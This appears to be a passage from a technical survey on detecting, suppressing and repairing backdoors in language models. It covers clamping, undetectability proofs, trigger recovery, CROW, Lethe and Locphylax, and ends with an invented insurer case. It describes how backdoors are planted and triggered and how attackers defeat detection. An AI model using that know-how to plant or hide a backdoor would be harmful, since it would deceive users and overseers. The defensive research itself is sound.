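If these features cause the backdoor behaviour, resetting them should stop it. Zeng and colleagues tested this with feature clamping, which works while the model runs:

1. Record each feature's average activation, and how much it varies, on a small set of clean inputs.
2. Measure the average activation on the inputs to be protected, and select the features that have moved furthest relative to their normal variation.
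3. Replace the activations of those features with values from a reference model.
4. Convert the result back into a hidden state and let the model continue. The part of the original state that the autoencoder cannot represent stays as it was.

The defender does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's target to use the procedure. The reference model was either the original base model or a clean model fine-tuned for the same task.

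| Reference | Dirty-label: ASR of 10.8% or less | Dirty-label: highest ASR | Clean-label: ASR of 15.4% or less | Clean-label: highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuned model | 27 of 27 | 10.8% | 27 of 27 | 15.4% |
| Base model | 24 of 27 | 23.7% | 24 of 27 | 28.2% |

Without clamping, the attack success rate was above 90% in most of these tests. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within one percentage point of that of a never-poisoned model when the fine-tuned reference was used, and was up to about four points lower when the base model was the reference.

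Clamping changes no parameters, so the backdoor remains and returns when clamping stops. Zeng and colleagues' clamping method still suppressed both dirty-label and clean-label attacks, which somewhat weakens their view that the difference between the two makes a unified defence difficult.

The results are probably a best case. For each test, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest ASR they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and choosing that setting requires triggered inputs. Selecting the features could also be much harder in real use. The interaction feature in the table rises from 0.4 to 14.1 when the trigger is present, which is easy to see if every protected input contains the trigger. If only 100 inputs in a million contain it, the feature's average rises by just 0.0014, which would be too little to stand out.

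All the backdoors in this study came from data poisoning, and the tasks were mostly classification. It is unknown whether a backdoor planted by editing the weights relies on similar features. Running the same four conditions on an edited model instead of the poisoned one could show whether it does.

### What proofs of undetectable backdoors cover

Defenders cannot always avoid these problems by finding the backdoor before deployment. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding it is practically impossible for some models.

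They give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that tells it how to change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $D$ can distinguish the backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained one $h$:

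$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right| \approx 0$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. The proofs cover three constructions.

| Construction | Models covered | What the defender can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Its answers to chosen inputs | Nobody can forge the signature without the key |
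| Random Fourier features | Classifiers built on fixed random features | The weights, training data and random numbers used | Certain problems about lattices are hard |
| Random ReLU network | Simple networks with one hidden layer | The same | Finding a hidden clique in a random graph is hard |

In the signature construction, the classifier contains an extra circuit that checks whether the input carries a valid signature and changes the answer if it does. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, so testing with more prompts may never reveal a backdoor. However, someone who can read the weights may find the checking circuit.

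The other two constructions are undetectable even to a defender who has the weights. The attacker trains the model correctly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, which look like ordinary random numbers but contain a secret direction.

All three proofs rest on assumptions that cryptographers and complexity theorists consider plausible but have not proved. They also show only that a skilled attacker could build such a backdoor, not that BadEdit or a typical poisoned model is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably fail their stricter test, because known statistical methods can find its traces.

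An undetectable backdoor may still be possible to suppress. Nobody without the key can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, but the attacker supplies one by using the backdoor. A defender who ran both classifiers would see them disagree on that input. The proofs therefore do not rule out a defence such as CleanGen, though the defender still has the practical difficulty of finding a suitable reference model.

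Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that works without detecting the backdoor. It adds random noise to the input before classification, which can disrupt the attacker's small change. The defender must know roughly how large that change can be. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare a change that survives it, and in the extreme case the noise needed to disrupt it would make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs. The method is designed for numerical inputs, and a text prompt has no obvious equivalent of a slight random change to every value.

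### What remains open for language models

None of these proofs covers a large language model trained in the usual way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews two attempts to go further. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into transformer language models so that no efficient search can trigger the backdoor, even with access to the weights. A defender might still be able to tell that such a model has been altered. Kalavasis and colleagues proposed a method that hides a backdoor from someone with full access to the weights, but it is mainly theoretical and they did not demonstrate it on real-world models.

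Eggen and colleagues adapted the random-network construction to two modern image classifiers, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer. They changed only the weights of the output layer, strengthening a direction that already separated two classes. In 16 tests, the backdoored models gave the attacker's label for 85% to 100% of triggered images. The researchers argue that the change is hard to detect but do not prove it, because nobody has a mathematical description of how trained weights are usually distributed. They also assume that the defender has no clean model to compare with and cannot train one.

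A defence that relies on a clean reference model can also fail if the reference has the same weakness that the attacker exploited. In these tests, the same triggered images also fooled the clean models in 0% to 96% of cases. In the test with the highest figure, the backdoor raised the rate only from 96% to 100%, so comparing the two models would have caught almost nothing. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens with language models.

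## Repairing or rejecting a suspect model

A defender who has the weights can try to remove the backdoor instead of suppressing its output. A successful repair protects every copy made afterwards, including those that run without CleanGen or a detector. Most teams would first try fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data.

### Why clean fine-tuning often fails

Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them may barely change the backdoor. Suppose a neuron with activation $a$ passes $a \cdot w$ to the next layer. The gradient for the weight $w$ is proportional to $a$. If the neuron responds only to the trigger, $a$ is close to zero on every clean example and $w$ hardly changes. Real backdoors share more components with the model's normal behavior than this, so the results of training on clean examples vary.

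*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested 17 backdoored language models with 360 million parameters each. The models answered questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, unless a trigger such as "Zenith protocol:" made them agree with the user. One pass of fine-tuning on clean data lowered the average attack success rate only from 100% to 99%.

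Khilar then identified the token most likely to belong to the trigger and edited the first six layers so that they no longer responded to it. An edit of this kind usually has the form

$$W' = W\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{x^\top x}\right)$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix and $x$ is the token's vector. The new matrix gives $W'x = 0$ and treats vectors at right angles to $x$ as before. A repaired model passed if its ASR was below 10%, its two accuracy scores stayed within five percentage points of the original and its perplexity stayed within 5%.

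| Change to the model | Average ASR | Accuracy without the trigger | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | – |
| Clean fine-tuning, one pass | 99% | 87% | 0 of 17 |
| Remove the top-ranked token | 14% | 82% | 14 of 17 |
| Remove the top three tokens | 30% | 61% | 6 of 17 |
| Remove a random token | 65% | 84% | 0 of 17 |

The average of 14% includes three failures among otherwise good results. In one model the method wrongly picked "phase", which came from a harmless phrase in the training data, and in another it wrongly picked "capital", which appears in the questions. Judging from the printed averages and spreads, the ASR stayed at about 100% in both, and removing "capital" also cut accuracy to about 3%. In the third, the method picked the right token, but the ASR was still about one third.

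Khilar used these models while developing the method, so they are not an independent test. Deleting the same token from the prompt is simpler and worked about as well. On six other models, deletion left an average ASR of 5%, compared with 10% for the edit, and did not reduce accuracy. The edit's one advantage is that it is stored in the weights, so it remains in place when the model is copied.

Fine-tuning did better against weight edits in Chen and colleagues' tests of Lethe. The table averages their results for GPT2-XL, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on two classification tasks. CBA, the only data-poisoning attack in the table, needs several trigger words at once. BEEAR is another repair method based on fine-tuning.

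| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | BEEAR | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 93% | 6% | 36% | 6% | 2% |
| ROME | 92% | 22% | 32% | 12% | 2% |
| MEMIT | 94% | 11% | 46% | 10% | 3% |
| CBA | 96% | 84% | 34% | 38% | 4% |

Chen and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that backdoors planted by model editing survive fine-tuning particularly well, but their own results suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that fine-tuning also taught the edited models the task, which may have overwritten the edit. After BadEdit, it raised GPT2-XL's accuracy on tweets from 72% to 91%. The training was also much heavier than a quick repair, taking over three and a half hours for Llama 2 on the tweets, so a defender with 100 clean examples should not expect the same result.

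### Recovering the trigger

Khilar's edit depends on finding part of the trigger. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted relative and never runs the suspect. For each token $k$, it measures how strongly the weight difference $\Delta W$ acts on the token's vector $x_k$ and compares this with the normal range:

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\,x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

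The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from pairs of clean fine-tuned models. Correcting for them is essential because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The defender therefore needs the clean base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it.

With the procedure fixed in advance, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were of two kinds. But attackers who knew the method defeated it. One left the first 13 layers untrained and filled them with random noise, which reduced recovery to 0 of 8 models and left the attack success rate at 100%. Another added the method's statistic to the training objective as a penalty, also without weakening the backdoor. All the models had at most half a billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method works at the size most companies deploy.

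Searching for a trigger by running the model has had mixed results. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, where gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as randomly chosen sentences did. A newer method that tries 510 decoding configurations detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

A defender may not need to know the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* searches for any three-token string that makes the model answer harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and unrelated to the real triggers, but they worked almost as well. On Llama 2, their average attack success rate was 80%, compared with 82% for the real triggers.

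Such a string does not prove that the model has a backdoor. Min and colleagues ran a similar search on a clean Llama 2 chat model and made it comply with harmful requests in 63% of cases. A defender should therefore also run the search on a comparable clean model.

### Weakening critical neurons

The pruning method, DeCNIP, uses the strings it finds to locate the neurons involved. It records each neuron's average activation on harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with a recovered string. If the string raises a neuron's activation sharply or reverses its sign, DeCNIP multiplies the neuron's weights by a small factor. This affects about 0.1% of neurons.

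Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 65% to 3%, while CROW reduced it to 45%. Two of the attacks supposedly edited the weights, although the labels make this uncertain for one of them. The averages also don't separate edited models from poisoned ones. Fine-tuning on safety examples did as well as DeCNIP on Gemma and two Qwen models, leaving an ASR of 1% to 3%, but it left an ASR of more than 50% on two Llama models.

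DeCNIP searches only for strings that unlock harmful answers, so it would not find a trigger that inserts an advertisement. It also keeps a string only if its attack success rate exceeds 90% of the original trigger's rate, which a defender cannot know in practice. The paper gives the damping factor as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. The difference matters because, in its tests, very low values badly damaged the model's general ability.

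### CROW: keeping the layers consistent

CROW, from Min and colleagues, does not need a trigger or a second model. It relies on their observation that triggers disrupt the normally smooth change in a model's hidden states from layer to layer. CROW measures this with a consistency loss,

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \text{average of } \left[1-\cos\left(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\right)\right]$$

where $H_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state for token $t$ at layer $l$, and the average covers all tokens and layers. The loss is zero if consecutive states point in the same direction.

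For each batch of clean text, CROW first shifts the input embeddings slightly in the direction that increases this loss, to imitate the effect of an unknown trigger. It then trains the model to keep its layers consistent despite the shift while still predicting the clean text:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the consistency loss on the shifted input, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to CleanGen's threshold) sets the strength of the repair. With 100 clean examples, the repair took less than four minutes on one data-centre graphics card. The table shows average ASRs for five backdoors that make a model refuse requests.

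| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

CleanGen often lets these stock refusals through, so a repair is useful here. Some individual results are still weaker than the averages, including an attack success rate of 25% for one attack on the larger Llama model.

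A stronger repair can reduce the model's quality. On a code model, raising $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 lowered the ASR from 0.9% to zero but also the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. On the smaller Llama model, a slightly higher $\alpha$ reduced the ASR of one attack from 20% to below 3%. Min and colleagues could tell that the lower setting was too weak because they had the trigger, but a defender without it can measure only the loss of quality.

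CROW's success also depends on the attack. It did almost nothing against jailbreaking backdoors in BackdoorLLM, and it left most clean-label attacks intact in a later study. It may have failed against jailbreaking because its clean examples are ordinary instructions, which don't teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Min and colleagues used only data poisoning in their main experiments, and they say attacks designed to evade CROW remain untested.

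### Lethe: merging with a clean model

Chen and colleagues' Lethe dilutes the backdoor. The defender fine-tunes a clean base model on about 10% of the training data and merges the result with the suspect. Suppose both models descend from the same base weights $\theta_0$, the suspect's training added $\Delta_s$ and the defender's added $\Delta_c$. A linear merge gives

$$\theta = \theta_0 + (1-t)\,\Delta_s + t\,\Delta_c$$

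At $t = 0.5$, half of the attacker's change remains, which may be too little to activate the backdoor. Mixing the weights also weakens the effect of the suspect model's useful training, but the clean model restores some of it. By default, Lethe follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the principle is the same.

Lethe's main weakness, which also follows from the formula, is that merging does not dilute a backdoor in $\theta_0$, because both models contain it. Lethe therefore needs a clean base model, as does a CleanGen reference built from the same base. Chen and colleagues assume that a customer gives a trusted base model and the training data to an outside firm, which plants the backdoor. Someone who downloads a finished model may have neither a trusted base model nor the training data.

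At inference time, Lethe's second part looks up important words from the prompt in a dictionary database and adds their definitions to the prompt. On Llama 2, merging alone reduced the attack success rate of CBA on tweets from 100% to 13%. Adding the definitions reduced it to 3%, but anyone who copies only the merged weights doesn't get this further reduction.

The definitions sometimes fail. Chen and colleagues examined 20 of these failures. The chosen words were uninformative in seven, the definitions did not fit the context in five, and nothing was obviously wrong in eight. They also tested an attacker who prepared for the merge by subtracting a clean model's weights. Against this attacker, they report an attack success rate after Lethe of 15% in their table but 9% in their text.

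Lethe has the best published results on edited weights, although those tests cover only classification. It caused almost no loss of accuracy on a model without a backdoor, which matters because a defender may never learn whether the suspect had one. If no clean data exist, generated examples may be good enough. With 1,600 examples from GPT-5, the ASR was 7% instead of 3%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 86%.

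### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, propose a method called Locphylax that deliberately adds backdoors to the suspect:

1. The defender trains the model to give a harmless fixed reply to two new triggers. An extra loss pulls the final hidden states for the two triggers together.
2. The attacker's trigger, which the defender doesn't know, tends to move into the same region and produce the same reply.
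3. The defender fine-tunes the model to answer normally when the two known triggers are present, which should also correct its response to the attacker's.

In one example, the attacker's trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model begin its answer with "Aha". The defenders trained the model to respond to two more triggers with "What can I say". Lin and colleagues think this training is so strong that it overwrites the old response. This explains their observations but doesn't prove that every backdoor will behave this way.

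The triggers tested were a word, a phrase and a paragraph. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for backdoors planted by fine-tuning. PDB is an earlier method that also adds a defensive backdoor, and Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with clean ones before fine-tuning.

| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | PDB | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
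| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 39.0% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Task accuracy hardly changed. Lin and colleagues also tested Locphylax on edited models, but their headline ASR of 4.41% is the average of the three results above and doesn't include those tests. After using the method, a defender should test the two added triggers, because an incomplete third step would leave the model with new backdoors.

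*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (ICLR 2026) uses artificial backdoors to find out what backdoors have in common. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and compares them with clean counterparts. Changes that recur across the copies form a "backdoor signature". The defender then neutralises the parts of the suspect model that match this signature and restores fluency with light fine-tuning.

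The method targets a general pattern because the paper finds that backdoors are stored redundantly across many layers. Khilar's results fit this finding, since restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%, even though those weights revealed the trigger.

It is less clear whether one signature can work for both poisoned and edited models. *Plato's Form* (2026), which proposes a service that repairs submitted models, compared a model poisoned with CBA and one edited with BadEdit. Both had a stronger backdoor signal than clean models, but the strength differed between the two, so a threshold tuned on one kind of attack may not suit the other.

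### Combining repair with CleanGen

CleanGen can also be run on a repaired model, which may still contain a weakened backdoor, but a partial repair can make CleanGen less effective. CleanGen replaces a token when the suspect model's probability for it, divided by the reference model's, reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20, the reference model gives the attacker's token a probability of 0.02, and both models sample at temperature 1. CleanGen then replaces the token only if the suspect model gives it a probability of at least 0.4. If a repair lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.3, CleanGen no longer replaces the token, and it appears 30% of the time, compared with about 2% when CleanGen was run on the unrepaired model.

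| Target model | Probability of the attacker's token | Suspicion score | CleanGen's action | How often the token appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.98 | 49 | Replaces it | About 2% |
| After partial repair | 0.35 | 17.5 | Keeps it | About 35% |

In this invented example, CleanGen alone protects the user better than CleanGen with the repair. A threshold of 10 would fix this, with the usual harm to ordinary replies. Repair could likewise remove the signal used by detectors that look for near-certain tokens. The defender therefore has to test the repaired model and the inference-time defences together.

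Nor should the repaired model serve as its own reference, which Li and colleagues assume does not respond to the same trigger.

### A decision procedure

1. Compare checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and with a function such as SHA-256 any change to the file produces a different code. If the code matches the one on the original developer's own site, nobody altered the file after its release. It does not rule out a backdoor that the developer, or poisoned training data, had already introduced. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as conversion to another format.
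2. Replace the suspect if a trusted model does the job well enough. If the defender has a clean base model and the training data, retraining is usually safer than repair, because the new model doesn't start from the suspect's weights.
3. Otherwise, repair a copy and keep the original for comparison. Merging suits a defender with a clean ancestor. Without one, CROW and Locphylax are options, since they need only clean data and access to the weights.
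4. Retest the repaired model on its normal work, including rare but important tasks. The attacker's trigger is unknown, so plant test backdoors in copies of the suspect, some by poisoning and some by editing, and apply exactly the same repair to them. Good results on these copies do not prove that the attacker's backdoor is gone, but poor results are a reason to reject the repair.
5. Keep a decoding defence and a detector running, and test them on the repaired copies. If important attacks still get through, or if even one success would be unacceptable, don't deploy the model.

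If a model cannot be modified, for example because it sits behind a hosted service, the only options are to replace it or to use inference-time defences. In the fourth step, the best standard for judging lost quality is a clean model trained for the same task, because a backdoored model may already perform badly. *TARE* (2026) also recommends comparing against an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned.

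### An insurer's suspect model

Suppose an insurer pays a contractor to fine-tune a public model on 20,000 examples so that it can draft replies to claims. The insurer then learns that intruders had access to the contractor's systems during the work. The figures below are invented.

The insurer's copy of the base model matches the developer's checksum. The fine-tuned model has no trusted checksum, because only the contractor could have supplied one. A match with the contractor's checksum would show that the file arrived intact, but not that it had no backdoor when the contractor sent it.

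The base model writes acceptable replies to 71% of test claims and the contractor's model to 90%, so the base model is not a good enough replacement. The insurer starts retraining the base model on the insurer's original copy of the examples, which the intruders could not reach. This will take three weeks, and staff need the drafting tool in the meantime.

Since the insurer trusts the base model, it fine-tunes a clean version on 2,000 examples and merges it with the contractor's model. The merged model writes acceptable replies to 88% of test claims. The insurer also plants three test backdoors in copies of the contractor's model and repairs the copies the same way. It then adds CleanGen, with a reference built from the base model, and a detector for runs of near-certain tokens. Each attack success rate (ASR) is measured on 200 triggered prompts.

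| Test backdoor | Before repair | After merging | With CleanGen | With CleanGen and the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a link to a false payment page (poisoned) | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommends rejecting a valid claim (edited) | 88% | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Refuses to answer (poisoned) | 94% | 21% | 19% | 2% |

CleanGen stops the link but few of the refusals. The detector catches most of the refusals. Neither defence is very effective against the recommendation to reject a claim, which is phrased in ordinary language that varies between responses.

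The insurer therefore lets the merged model draft only acknowledgements and requests for documents, and staff write every decision on a claim. When the detector flags a draft, a person writes the reply instead. After three weeks, the retrained model passes the same tests on ordinary claims. The insurer then deploys it and deletes all copies of the contractor's model and the merged version.
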